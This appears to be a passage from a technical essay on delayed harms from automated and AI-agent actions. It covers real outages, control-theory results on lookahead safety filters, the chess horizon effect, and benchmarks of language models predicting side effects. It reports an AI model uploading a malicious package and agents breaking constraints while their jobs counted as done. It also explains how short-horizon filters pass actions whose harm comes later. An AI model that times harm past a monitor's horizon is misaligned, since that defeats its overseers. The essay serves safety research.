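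The delay lasted 14 days, but nothing in the code set that length. The policy change that triggered the code could have come an hour after the release, or never. The service's health during those two weeks was no evidence about code that had not yet run, though an observer might have taken it as growing evidence that the release was safe.

Google had released the code in stages, but the policy data that triggered it went everywhere at once, so the staged checks applied only to the code. Neither the code nor the data would have caused harm without the other. Someone evaluating the policy change on 12 June would have needed to know about the code from 29 May to predict the crash.

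Wrong settings can lie dormant in the same way. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) calls these latent configuration errors. The program starts normally, and the error does harm only when the program later uses the setting. In one of the paper's cases, an administrator of the web proxy Squid had entered a path to a file that did not exist, and Squid used the path only when it rotated its logs. After days of normal operation, the error hung the system for more than seven hours and took 48 hours to diagnose.

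To find out how common such settings were, Xu and colleagues examined 182 reliability settings in six widely used programs, including the web server Apache and the database MySQL. The settings controlled features such as backups, error handling and switching to a standby machine. For each setting, the researchers compared the code that checks it at start-up with the code that uses it later. Where an error could pass the check and still break the later code, they put the error into a real configuration file, started the program and created the conditions that would expose it. To test the standby settings of the file system HDFS, for example, they killed the active main server and checked whether the standby took over.

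The researchers confirmed that 37 of the 182 settings, or 20.3%, could hide an error. The share ranged from 4.7% in MySQL to 38.6% in HDFS. These figures are a decade old and probably overstate the problem for settings in general, because the researchers chose features that programs rarely use until something goes wrong.

Xu and colleagues also examined records of customers' configuration problems at a large storage company. Latent errors accounted for 47.6% of all cases but 75% of the high-severity ones. They took about 30% longer to diagnose on average and about four times as long at the median. Many of these errors disable a safety feature and so come to light during some other failure, which is a plausible reason for their severity. The figures don't show how long a typical error stays hidden, which is what a designer of lookahead would most like to know.

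The same researchers built PCheck, a tool that runs when a program starts. It executes a copy of the code that would later use each setting, with side effects removed, and checks for crashes and error codes. It caught more than 75% of 58 real latent errors. PCheck is in effect a lookahead that skips ahead to the point where the setting is used. Such a test would reveal Squid's missing file on the first day.

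PCheck would not have saved the invoices, however, because thirty days is a valid retention period and the clean-up job would have run without an error. A test like this can show that a delayed step will work, but not that anybody wants the result. Its answer can also go out of date, for example if someone deletes a file after the check, so PCheck can repeat its checks periodically while the program runs.

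### Later users of data

Cloudflare's permissions change at 11:05 let database users see details of tables that they could already reach indirectly, as its engineers intended. But the query behind the bot-detection file listed the columns of a table without specifying a database, on the assumption that the results would come from only one. After the change, the query also returned columns from a second database, and the file filled up with duplicates.

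The software that read the file had room for 200 traits, well above the 60 or so it normally used. The bad file contained more than 200, and the software crashed.

This type of delay begins when someone changes data or who can see it, and ends when another program or person relies on the old arrangement. Until then, the data can pass every check its owner knows about. The delay at Cloudflare was only 15 or 23 minutes, depending on which of the company's start times is right, because a program rebuilt the file every five minutes. If the reader had been an accountant who opened the table once a year, the delay could have been months.

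The owner of the data often has no list of the programs that read it. A lookahead that simulated the database perfectly would still have missed the outage unless it also simulated the job that built the file and the software that loaded the file.

Both systems in this case had a weakness, though neither weakness had caused trouble before the permissions changed. The query relied on an assumption that nobody enforced, and the software could have rejected the file and kept the previous one. Cloudflare's planned repairs include checking its own configuration files as carefully as files from users. Joe Vaccaro, an executive at the network company Cisco, is too generous to both systems when he uses the case in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) as an example of correct parts that fail in combination: "One system's correct output exceeded another system's correct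 constraint."

A crash at least exposes the fault, but a plausible wrong value can spread much further than an invalid one before anyone notices. Some of Cloudflare's customers were on an older version of the software, which gave every visitor a bot score of zero instead of crashing. No error appeared on their sites, but customers whose rules blocked likely bots would have turned away large numbers of real people.

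Even a repair can trigger the delayed effect of an earlier action. On 7 October 2025, a customer's configuration change exposed a defect in Azure Front Door and produced a faulty record. A protection system correctly stopped the record from spreading but did not remove it. Two days later, engineers bypassed that protection while clearing out stuck records by hand. The record then reached more servers and set off a second defect there, with effects mainly in Africa and Europe, as Tiwari and colleagues report.

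### Expiry

Certificates, passwords and backups often expire some time after somebody issues or renews them, on a date that anyone with access can usually look up. The harmful action is typically one that prevents the next renewal, and everything keeps working until the expiry date.

Suppose an agent cleaning up a web server deletes a script that looks unused. The script renews the certificate that lets browsers verify the site, and the current certificate has 60 days left. Visitors notice nothing until it expires, when their browsers start to warn them away from the site. The expiry date was available from the start, but the agent would have had to connect the script with the certificate to know that the date mattered.

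A reversible action can become permanent when a backup or retention period expires. If the company in the invoice case had kept nightly backups for 30 days, it could have restored the invoices until the last backup from before the deletion expired. An employee who first looked for an old invoice in the sixth week would have been too late. Every backup after the deletion would have completed successfully, but none would have contained the invoices.

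Some lifetimes last only minutes, such as the leases in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it by checking in with the machine every few minutes. These check-ins depended on DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 23:48, and the leases ran out gradually over the next two and a half hours. Virtual servers that were already running carried on normally, so their users had no sign of a problem, but a machine without a lease could not accept a new virtual server.

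That restriction then affected Redshift, the company's service for analysing large datasets. Some Redshift machines could not refresh their credentials. When the credentials expired, an automatic process tried to replace the machines, but the new ones could not start. The databases on the old machines became unavailable in the meantime. AWS restored the last of these databases at 04:05 on 21 October, more than 25 hours after it had repaired the DNS records.

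A chain of automatic changes like this is a cascade. The safety measure that replaced the machines normally keeps Redshift running, but here it caused damage because it depended on another service that had already failed. A lookahead starting from the missing DNS record would have had to follow the effects through the leases, then the credentials, then the replacement process to predict the outcome.

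### Overload that outlasts its cause

Repairing the DNS records did not restore EC2. Leases had expired on so many machines that the management program could not set up new leases before the attempts timed out. Each failed attempt added more work to the queue, a condition AWS calls congestive collapse.

An example with invented numbers shows how a system can get stuck this way. Suppose a program handles 100 requests a minute, and the sender of each request gives up after five minutes and tries again. With 400 requests in the queue, the last one waits four minutes and succeeds. With 2,000, the program handles 500 in time. The other 1,500 expire but stay in the queue, and their senders add 1,500 new requests behind them. The program needs 15 minutes to work through the expired requests, so the new ones expire too. It stays fully busy but handles no more requests in time, even though nothing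 is broken any more.

This delay lasts from the start of the overload until the queue drains or somebody intervenes. Because the service keeps failing after the original fault is gone, an observer can easily misdiagnose the problem.

AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this. After several attempts to fix it, they limited the incoming work at 04:14 and began to restart the management program's machines, which emptied the queues. The leases were back by 05:28, but the delay had created a second backlog, of network settings for new servers. Until 10:36, a new server might start without a working connection.

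The missing connections also caused problems with AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, test each server and remove it if it fails. They were testing servers whose network settings had not arrived yet, so the same server could fail one test and pass the next. As a result, the load balancers removed healthy capacity until engineers switched off part of the automatic removal at 09:36.

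EC2 returned to normal at 13:50. The DNS records had been missing for 2 hours and 37 minutes, and EC2 took another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover.

The other two outages had milder versions of the same problem. Google's engineers switched off the faulty code within 40 minutes, but in some of the larger regions so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read from. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random and increasing time before each retry, but Service Control did not do this properly. One large region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customers' control panel from 14:40 to 15:30, after the company had replaced the bad file.

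An agent that restores a setting doesn't necessarily restore the system's state. Suppose an agent lowers a limit on a busy server, notices errors after a few minutes and puts the old value back. Although the settings are the same as before, the queue has changed, and the server may stay overloaded for hours. In control terms, a policy that kept the system safe when it started in the old state may not bring it back from the new one.

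### Delayed harm from AI agents

There is much less evidence about AI agents than about ordinary automation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where the harm depended on who downloaded it later. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) reports that 15 real systems had run the package in less than an hour. That action was harmful from the start, whereas the more common worry is an ordinary change that passes its checks and goes wrong afterwards, as in the invoice example. The available figures on such changes are mostly indirect.

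*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI-written code. The software engineer paddo (2026) cites two more sources in *The Rollback Is the Product*. In a June 2026 survey of 200 engineering leaders by the monitoring company New Relic, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human code at the moment of review, and 78% reported more incidents in live systems that they could trace to it. Faros AI, which analyses data from software teams, found a 31.3% rise in changes merged without review across 22,000 developers.

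Delayed effects would make code look good in review and then fail in use. But the survey would give the same result if AI-written code were no more likely to fail and companies were releasing more of it or reading less of it. As paddo points out, neither source matches a reviewed change with its later failure, so neither can be used to tell these explanations apart or to estimate a typical delay.

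That matching is difficult for the same reasons that prediction is. Google's outage is recorded under 12 June, the date of the policy change, but the faulty code dates from 29 May. If an agent had written that code, its session would have ended two weeks before the crash with every test passed, and a study that scored agents at the end of each session would have counted the task as a success. An investigator would have to trace the failure back to the faulty code and then find out who or what had written it.

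The number of changes agents make is growing quickly. According to paddo, the hosting company Vercel said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these were previews that never reached the public, so the figure is a better measure of who starts changes than of how many can do harm.

AI has also contributed to outages in systems that no agent touched. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that technology teams are rushing to fix security flaws that AI has found, and that some of the fixes have caused failures. These cases are weak evidence about agents' foresight, because the AI only found the flaws and people chose and installed the fixes.

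The most specific concerns so far are forecasts. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects companies to let agents respond first when a service fails, and expects this to work in many cases. Hochstein's concern is a complex outage in which an agent's repairs make things worse before a person gets involved. People would then have to understand the original fault and the effects of the repairs together, possibly while the agent was still making changes. During the AWS outage, for example, an agent that kept retrying failed launches would have added work to queues that were already too long.

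## How delay defeats a fixed lookahead, and how long a lookahead must be

Control engineers have a simple model of delay, in which every action takes effect $d$ steps after the controller chooses it:

$$x(t+1) = f\bigl(x(t),\, u(t-d)\bigr).$$

The action under review at time $t$, $u(t)$, first enters the equation for $x(t+d+1)$. Earlier actions have already determined the states $x(t+1), \ldots, x(t+d)$, so the agent's current proposal cannot change them.

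A safety filter with a horizon of $N$ steps checks the states from $x(t+1)$ to $x(t+N)$. If $N \le d$, none of these states depends on $u(t)$, so as long as the earlier actions keep them safe, the filter passes every proposal, however harmful. Adding a terminal set makes no difference, because the plan ends in the same state $x(t+N)$ for every proposal.

Suppose the brakes of the car in the earlier examples can still slow it by 5 metres per second every second, but respond one second after the driver presses the pedal. The car is 70 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the driver coasted during the previous second. The filter predicts one second ahead and requires the plan to end with more room than the car needs to stop. If the driver proposes to keep coasting, the filter predicts a gap of 50 metres and a stopping distance of 40, so it passes the proposal. It would have made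 the same prediction if the driver had proposed full braking.

One second later, the coasting command takes effect. The filter now predicts a gap of 30 metres and a stopping distance of 40 metres, and no new command can change that because the brakes will not respond in time. If the driver had braked fully at 70 metres, the filter would now predict a gap of 32.5 metres and a stopping distance of 22.5 metres.

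Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, conclude that checking safety at the current state is inadequate for choosing a delayed action. The lookahead must be at least as long as the number of steps before a constraint first depends on the action, which control engineers call the relative degree. A shorter lookahead gives the same result for a harmful action as for a harmless one.

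In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025) tested a filter on a simulated object with limits on its position and speed. The object responded to commands one step late, and neither the controller nor the filter accounted for this delay. The object stayed within its limits when the filter's horizon was longer than the delay, so the filter did not need the delay's exact length. The method assumes linear dynamics and an action that stays constant over the horizon.

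### Adding pending actions to the state

The car's filter went wrong because "50 metres away at 20 metres per second" leaves out the command still on its way to the brakes. The car can stop in time if that command is full braking, but not if it is coasting.

The standard repair is to put the pending actions into the state:

$$z(t) = \bigl(x(t),\, u(t-d),\, \ldots,\, u(t-1)\bigr).$$

At each step, the oldest action on the list takes effect and drops off, and the new action joins the end. A proposal now changes the next augmented state, $z(t+1)$, so the equation no longer contains a delay. The proof of recursive feasibility applies again, provided the terminal set is a set of augmented states. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) concludes that the controller must now base its choice on past actions as well as the current state.

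Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020), in *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, worked out the form of the largest invariant set of augmented states for linear systems. Without disturbances, an augmented state belongs to this set if the system stays safe while the pending actions take effect and then ends up in the invariant set for the same system without delay. The augmented state of the car with coasting actions pending is outside the set because, although the car hits nothing during the next second, it then has too little room to stop.

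This result also saves a great deal of computation. If the state consists of $n$ numbers and each action consists of $m$, the augmented state has $n + md$ numbers, and calculating an invariant set for that many soon becomes intractable. Liu and colleagues need one only for the original $n$. The filter still has to predict $d$ steps forward, but the pending actions determine that path, so it doesn't have to search through alternatives.

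The filter's choices cannot affect safety during the first delay interval. The guarantee in *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (2022) therefore requires the system to stay safe throughout that interval, whereas a system without delay would only have to start in a safe state.

When there are disturbances, a longer delay requires a larger safety margin. The method shrinks the safe set by the largest error that disturbances could cause before the action takes effect. Suppose other users can change the amount of data on a disk by up to 1 gigabyte an hour. A forecast one hour ahead can be wrong by up to 1 gigabyte, and a forecast eleven hours ahead by up to 11, so the filter has to keep that much extra space free. Advance information about disturbances reduces the margin. Liu and colleagues extend their method to disturbances that the controller can preview,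 such as the curvature of the road ahead. A server's filter can get the same kind of information from a job schedule it can read.

The length of the delay may be uncertain. Kiss and colleagues treat the resulting prediction error as a bounded disturbance and add a margin that is largest near the edge of the safe set. This would work for a nightly job that sometimes starts a few minutes late, but it would not have worked for Google's faulty code, because that delay had no upper limit.

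For a server, the augmented state is the visible state together with all pending effects, such as queued jobs, half-finished rollouts and leases about to expire. This state belongs in the terminal set only if the server stays safe under the backup policy while all of these take effect. Somebody can often cancel a queued job, or restore a setting before a job reads it, whereas in the control model nobody can recall an action once the controller has sent it.

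### A deletion 1,320 steps away

Suppose that at 15:00 an agent cuts a company's retention period for support records from 90 days to 9. A deletion job runs at 02:00. The constraint is that every record from the past 90 days must exist. The filter simulates the server in 30-second steps.

The deletion is 11 hours, or 1,320 steps, away. A ten-step lookahead covers only five minutes, up to 15:05. All the records still exist in every state it predicts, so the filter passes the change.

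This case differs slightly from the equation above because the setting changes at once. But the constraint applies to the records, and its relative degree is 1,320. Even a perfect prediction of the setting's new value gives a filter no basis for rejecting that value, unless someone has also written a constraint on the setting.

Simulating all 1,320 steps would be slow and unreliable. If each step took one second to simulate, checking this action would take 22 minutes. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and a single error spoiled the rest, the chance of a correct prediction at 02:00 would be $0.99^{1320}$, or about two in a million. This estimate is too pessimistic for a quiet server, where most steps change nothing and are easy to predict, but it shows why a longer horizon can make predictions less reliable.

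### Jumping to the next event

A simulation can skip from one event to the next instead of advancing in equal steps. Programs that simulate factories and queues often keep a list of future events in time order. They take the earliest event, apply its effects, add any new events it causes to the list, and move the clock to the next one.

On the company's server, the first event on such a list might be the deletion job at 02:00. The simulator runs the job with the new setting, 81 days of records disappear in the simulation, and the filter rejects the change after predicting one event. The list is also a compact form of the augmented state. It has one entry, while a list of pending actions in 30-second steps would have 1,320, nearly all of them blank.

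| Lookahead from 15:00 | Time reached | Reaches the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 30 seconds | 15:05 | No |
| 1,320 steps of 30 seconds | 02:00 | Yes, after 1,320 predictions |
| Next scheduled job | 02:00 | Yes, after one prediction |
| Next 1,000 events, including 50 user requests a second | 20 seconds after 15:00 | No |

The last row shows that the choice of events matters. At 50 requests a second, almost two million requests arrive before the job runs, and a simulator that counted each of them would do far worse than one with fixed steps. The simulator has to skip events that cannot affect the constraint, so it needs a record of which programs read which settings and data. Companies often lack this record, as the Cloudflare outage showed.

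The agent must also be able to read the schedule. It may have permission to edit a setting but not to list the jobs that use it, or the job may run on another team's machine. Some events have no date. A simulator can test a hypothetical policy change with blank fields, but it cannot place that change on a timeline.

The harmful event may also come well after the first event. Suppose the oldest record is 40 days old and the agent cuts the setting from 90 days to 60. The job then runs for about 20 nights before it deletes a record. A lookahead that stopped after one run would approve the change.

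### When a longer horizon is enough

A terminal set is often hard to find, but a long horizon can sometimes replace it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give one condition under which it can in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Their term "irrecoverable" generalizes the inevitable collision state to constraints of any kind. They assume that a number $H^*$ exists such that a violation always follows an irrecoverable state within $H^*$ steps.

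Under this assumption, a filter can search $H^*$ steps beyond the state that an action leads to. If it finds a safe path of that length, the state cannot be irrecoverable, because every path from an irrecoverable state would have failed by then. Some path from the state therefore avoids failure indefinitely.

For a car on an empty road, $H^*$ is the time the car needs to stop, which Fraichard also found to be a sufficient horizon when nothing else moves. With a terminal set, the horizon must instead cover the time the system needs to reach safety. For the circling vehicle, Wiltz and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this time from the turning radius, the safety margin and the top speed. With a radius of 5 metres and a margin of 1 metre, the vehicle needs at most about 27 metres to reach safety, or 2.7 seconds at 10 metres per second, however large the obstacle is.

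Thomas and colleagues use $H^*$ to train agents by trial and error. An agent that breaks a constraint receives a penalty $C$ at every later step, and the penalty must outweigh anything the agent could gain before the violation. They show that this holds if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest rewards per step. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.11 is enough if violations come within 10 steps. If they can take 1,320 steps, as in the retention example, the penalty has to exceed 577,000. With a smaller penalty, an agent could find it worthwhile to collect rewards in the meantime and accept the violation.

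The method worked well on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or, in one case, touching the ground with the head. With ten-step predictions, the robots earned rewards comparable to those of several methods without a world model and had far fewer violations. But in these tasks the consequences of a bad action appear quickly, and even here nobody knew the value of $H^*$. Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of 5 and 10 steps and kept 10 because it worked slightly better. They warn that a longer horizon gives prediction errors more chance to compound.

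Researchers in model predictive control have studied the same question for much longer. In *NMPC without terminal constraints*, a survey of controllers for nonlinear systems, Grüne considers the set $X_N$ of states from which some plan stays safe for $N$ steps. As $N$ grows, this set can only shrink or stay the same. Suppose it stops shrinking at $N_0$ steps and the controller uses a horizon $N$ of at least $N_0 + 1$. After one step of any safe $N$-step plan, the system is in $X_{N-1}$. Since $X_{N-1}$ and $X_N$ are the same set, another safe $N$-step plan exists, and the controller has recursive feasibility without a terminal set.

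Grüne works this out for an object whose position and speed must stay between $-1$ and $1$, and whose speed can change by at most $\bar{u}$ per step. The sets stop shrinking at $1/\bar{u} + 1$ steps, rounded up, where $1/\bar{u}$ is the number of steps the object needs to stop from top speed. That gives 3 steps for $\bar{u} = 0.5$, 11 for $0.1$ and 101 for $0.01$, so weaker control requires a longer lookahead.

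A controller can also get recursive feasibility from its objective. Suppose it pays a cost at each step for being away from a resting point, and the total future cost is never more than $\gamma$ times the present cost. (This $\gamma$ is not the discount factor.) Grüne shows that if a plan's total cost is at most $c$, the cost at its last step is at most

$$\gamma \left(\frac{\gamma - 1}{\gamma}\right)^{N-1} c.$$

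With $\gamma = 10$ and $c = 100$, this falls below 1 at a horizon of 67 steps. For a starting cost ten times as high, the horizon rises only to 89 steps. If all states that cost less than 1 lie in an invariant set around the resting point, the plan ends in that set even though no constraint requires it to. The argument still relies on the invariant set, but nobody has to calculate it. *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* (Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, 2014) needs the assumption about costs only near the resting point, but the horizon in its guarantee grows more than proportionally with the starting cost.

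This second result does not apply to a safety filter, because the filter minimizes the change to the agent's action, and that objective does not favor plans that move towards a resting point. The argument about shrinking sets still applies, since it holds for every acceptable plan, not just the optimal one.

In practice, controllers without terminal constraints often work with very short horizons. Grüne describes a simulation in which 64 moving points passed three obstacles without colliding, with a horizon of six steps of 0.02 seconds each. Grüne conjectures that the sets stop shrinking early in this case, which is consistent with how quickly the points can stop. A point at the top speed of 1 can slow by 12 per second, so it stops in a twelfth of a second, or just over four steps.

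The guarantees are harder to obtain than the good behaviour. Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, exclude dead ends by assuming that every permitted state has an action leading to another permitted state, but they add that finding a set of states with this property is hard. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, still call the condition very hard to ensure, and they report that doing without it typically requires very long horizons. Their own controller enlarges the region with a guarantee by putting extra weight on the cost of the last part of the plan, but it too needs a resting point as its target.

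### Why software rarely has such a bound

The same $H^*$ has to hold for every irrecoverable state. Liu and colleagues prove the weaker result that, in their linear systems, disturbances can force any state outside the largest invariant set to fail in a finite number of steps, but the number of steps depends on the state.

Suppose a server has 100 gigabytes free and gains slightly more data each day than its clean-up jobs can ever remove. The disk will be full in 100 days if the surplus is 1 gigabyte a day, and in 1,000 days if it is 0.1 gigabytes a day. For any fixed lookahead, a small enough surplus will fill the disk only after the lookahead ends.

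A car's speed and brakes limit how long it can take to stop, but delays in software depend on calendars, expiry dates and what other people do later. A bound on delay that is correct for today's jobs can become wrong when someone adds a monthly job.

Engineers can sometimes set an upper limit on the delay, as Microsoft did for one kind of fault with its 10-second repair to Azure Front Door. A company could also require every job to run at least once a day, but that would limit only the time until the next run. In the example with the 60-day setting, the harm came about 20 runs later.

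### Certifying only the next few seconds

Some systems have neither a terminal set nor a known $H^*$, because they discover their constraints as they go. For example, an engineer could certify that a robot is safe in a particular corridor of a busy building, and then someone could come round the corner with a trolley.

*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter for such conditions. Its fallback policies, unlike backup policies, are only manoeuvres worth trying, such as stopping or turning aside. The filter simulates many of them in parallel for a fixed time and keeps those that break no constraint on the current map. It then picks the one that leaves the largest range of actions open, and changes the robot's intended action as little as that choice allows.

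The result covers only the simulated time. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues state that a safe simulation does not ensure that the filter will find an acceptable action after the next sensor update. They do guarantee this when the library contains only certified backup policies and the dynamics and constraints stay fixed.

They tested the filter on a simulated robot in hospital corridors, in 100 cases that each had 50 moving people and two or three stretchers. The stretchers filled the corridor and travelled at 3 metres per second, slightly faster than the robot. Stopping left the robot in their path and reversing only postponed the collision, so the robot had to wait in a side room. With simulations of 7.2 seconds, the robot reached its goal in 86 cases, collided or ran out of acceptable actions in 12, and ran out of time in 2. The best filter with a single policy succeeded in 14 cases.

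Terminal sets can still help. The stretchers invalidated the rival filters' backup policies, which engineers had verified before the stretchers appeared. The rule for choosing among policies also mattered a great deal. A version that used the same library but chose the policy requiring the smallest change to the robot's action succeeded in only one case. When nobody can certify what will happen in the long term, keeping many actions available seems to matter more than changing the robot's action as little as possible.

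An agent on a company's server is often in a similar position, since it discovers other people's jobs and rules as it works. For the retention change, a ten-step lookahead could support the statement "no record disappears before 15:05", but not the much stronger claim that the change is safe.

### The horizon effect in computer chess

A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and scores the positions it reaches, for instance by counting pieces. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described the errors caused by how this scoring interacts with the rule for ending the search, and called them the horizon effect.

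*Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, an article from the chess publisher ChessBase, retells Berliner's classic example. Any human player can see that Black's pawns will capture White's bishop on the square a4, but an early program that looks about three half-moves ahead can miss this.

Suppose a chess program playing White searches three half-moves ahead and cannot save its bishop. After any ordinary move by White, Black takes the bishop on the second half-move, and the program counts a loss worth about three pawns. If White instead advances a pawn to attack a valuable black piece, Black takes the pawn on the second half-move, White moves on the third, and the search stops with the bishop still on the board. The program counts only one lost pawn, so it chooses this line. Black then takes the bishop anyway, and White has lost both. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland's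 definition of this effect, in which delaying moves push an inevitable loss beyond the maximum search depth and so hide it.

A program that chooses actions by their predicted results within a fixed horizon therefore misses late harm and also favours actions that delay harm past the horizon. An agent with a one-hour lookahead and an almost full disk might temporarily raise the storage limit instead of cleaning up properly, because the disk would then fill up at night, after the lookahead ends. A similar preference can arise without planning. A filter that rejects an agent's proposals until one passes removes the actions that do harm early and lets through those that do harm late.

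Chess programmers responded with quiescence search. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes the underlying error as evaluating a position before all possible exchanges are complete. When a program using quiescence search reaches its normal depth, it continues with forcing moves, such as captures, and scores the position only when none is pending.

The stopping rule also suits agents. An agent's lookahead could continue until no pending effect could break a constraint, rather than stop after ten steps. In the retention example, the simulation would continue past 15:05 because the deletion job was still pending.

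Chess players can also see the whole board, and the rules determine every possible capture, whereas an agent's action on a server may have a pending effect in a system that the agent cannot inspect. A chess game can contain at most 30 captures, but nightly jobs keep running, so a server never becomes quiet in the chess sense. The simulator would instead have to look for a repeating pattern, like the laps of the circling vehicle, in which another round of jobs changes nothing that matters. The 60-day setting shows that one uneventful round is not enough to establish such a pattern.

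Quiescence search is useful because it gives a program a sensible place to stop looking, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a terminal set does. A player can be losing in a position with no captures available, and the programs of the early 1970s suffered from the horizon effect even though they used quiescence procedures.

### Small risks at every step

A filter that limits only the risk at the next step has the same problem as the system with a 1% risk over 100 steps. If it allows a 0.1% risk at each step, the chance of 1,000 independent safe steps is $0.999^{1000}$, again about 37%. Most runs of this length can therefore fail even if every step stays within the filter's limit. For a 99% chance of 1,000 safe steps, the risk per step would have to be about one in 100,000.

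In practice, the risks at different steps may not be independent. If most violations come from one blind spot in the world model, they will cluster in the same runs, and more than 37% of runs may be free of them. Even if the risks are not independent, the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed their sum. With a risk of one in 100,000 per step, the chance over 1,000 steps is therefore at most 1%. With a risk of 0.1% per step, the sum is 100%, so this limit provides no assurance.

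*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for systems with random disturbances of unlimited size. Simulating the long term before every decision is often too slow, because the number of possible trajectories tends to grow exponentially with the horizon and rare failures take many samples to estimate. For example, a 0.1% risk would produce only about ten failures in 10,000 simulations.

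They solve this by calculating in advance, for each state, the probability that the system will stay safe over a long period. At run time, the controller checks only how an action would change that probability in the next instant, and keeps the probability from falling below a chosen level. They call this probabilistic invariance because the probability, rather than the state itself, stays within limits.

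Suppose two actions each carry a 0.1% risk at the next step. A server has a 99% chance of staying within its constraints for the next 24 hours after the first action, but only a 90% chance after the second. A limit on the risk per step allows both actions, while a required long-term probability of 95% rules out the second. The long-term requirement lets a short check account for later consequences, roughly as a terminal set does for a short plan.

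The number is hard to calculate. The method requires equations for the random dynamics and a controller with accurate information about the state, which on a server would have to include the pending effects. The number also depends on what happens after the action. Wang and colleagues define one probability for a system that keeps its present controller and another for a system that can switch to the best available policy. At 15:01 in the retention example, the records will almost certainly be gone by morning if nobody intervenes, but they will almost certainly survive if somebody restores the setting before 02:00.

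## How well language models predict the effects of their actions

A lookahead that jumps from event to event needs a simulator to predict each event's effects. For a company's server, that simulator is often a language model. In tests published in 2026, language models predicted the effects of actions poorly without access to the system's rules, and they still missed many effects when they had access.

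A forecast can go wrong because the model does not know a rule, or because early mistakes in a simulation carry over into later steps. The agent may also never run a simulation. Each problem needs a different remedy, so it matters which one a test measures.

### A business system with hidden rules

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark built on ServiceNow, a platform that organisations use to manage equipment, support requests and staff accounts. It contains more than 4,000 business rules, which are scripts that run when a record changes, and 55 active workflows, which are longer processes that can change several tables. Agents act through 108 tools but cannot see the workflows.

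In one example, a workflow lowers a user's security clearance by one level if the user holds more than three assets, such as laptops. A second workflow runs whenever a clearance changes and takes away any asset that requires a higher clearance than the user now has.

Suppose a user has clearance level 3 and three assets, one of which requires level 3. An agent assigns a fourth asset. The user's clearance drops to 2, and the second workflow removes the asset that required level 3. The agent sees only a message that the assignment succeeded. If it then assigns another asset that requires level 3, it breaks the company's rule on clearances, although the same assignment would have been allowed before the clearance dropped.

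The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, an agent has to complete a job of about 13 actions without breaking a stated constraint. Gupta and colleagues ran these jobs under two conditions. In one, the agent saw only the tools' responses. In the other, it also saw a log of every relevant database change, including those made by hidden workflows. These are the results from January 2026:

| Model | Job done, tool responses only | Done with constraints kept | Job done, with change log | Done with constraints kept |
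|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With only tool responses to go on, GPT-5.1 finished 11 of the 50 jobs and broke a constraint in 10 of those 11. A benchmark that checked only whether the job was done would have counted all 11 as successes.

The change log helped every model, but it shows the effects of an action only after the agent has taken it, so it doesn't provide foresight. In the clearance example, an agent with the log could have avoided the second mistake but not the loss of the first asset. Even with the log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a constraint in 14 of the 29 jobs it finished. Some jobs were impossible without a violation. Agents were instructed to report such cases, but no model recognised any of them.

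In another 50 tasks, which required no planning, the model received a finished sequence of actions and had to identify which constraint was broken and which action broke it. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases when given tool responses and in 24% to 42% when given the log. They did much better on sequences with a single violation than on those with several, whose logs were about twice as long. Even a complete record of the effects is hard for models to use when it runs to 100,000 tokens.

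### Scoring a forecast

To measure foresight directly, researchers ask a model to list the database changes that an action will cause, and then compare the list with the log. The usual score is the overlap between the two. If $P$ is the set of predicted changes and $A$ is the set of actual changes, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|P \cap A|}{|P \cup A|}.$$

In the strict form of the score, a predicted change counts only if the table, field and new value are all correct. The score falls when the model misses a change or predicts one that does not happen.

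*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the score works. Marking a supplier's invoice as fully matched set off six rules and caused 44 changes. A model given all six rules predicted 22 changes, of which 15 were right. The predicted and actual changes together include $22 + 44 - 15 = 51$ different changes, so the overlap is $15/51$, or about 29%.

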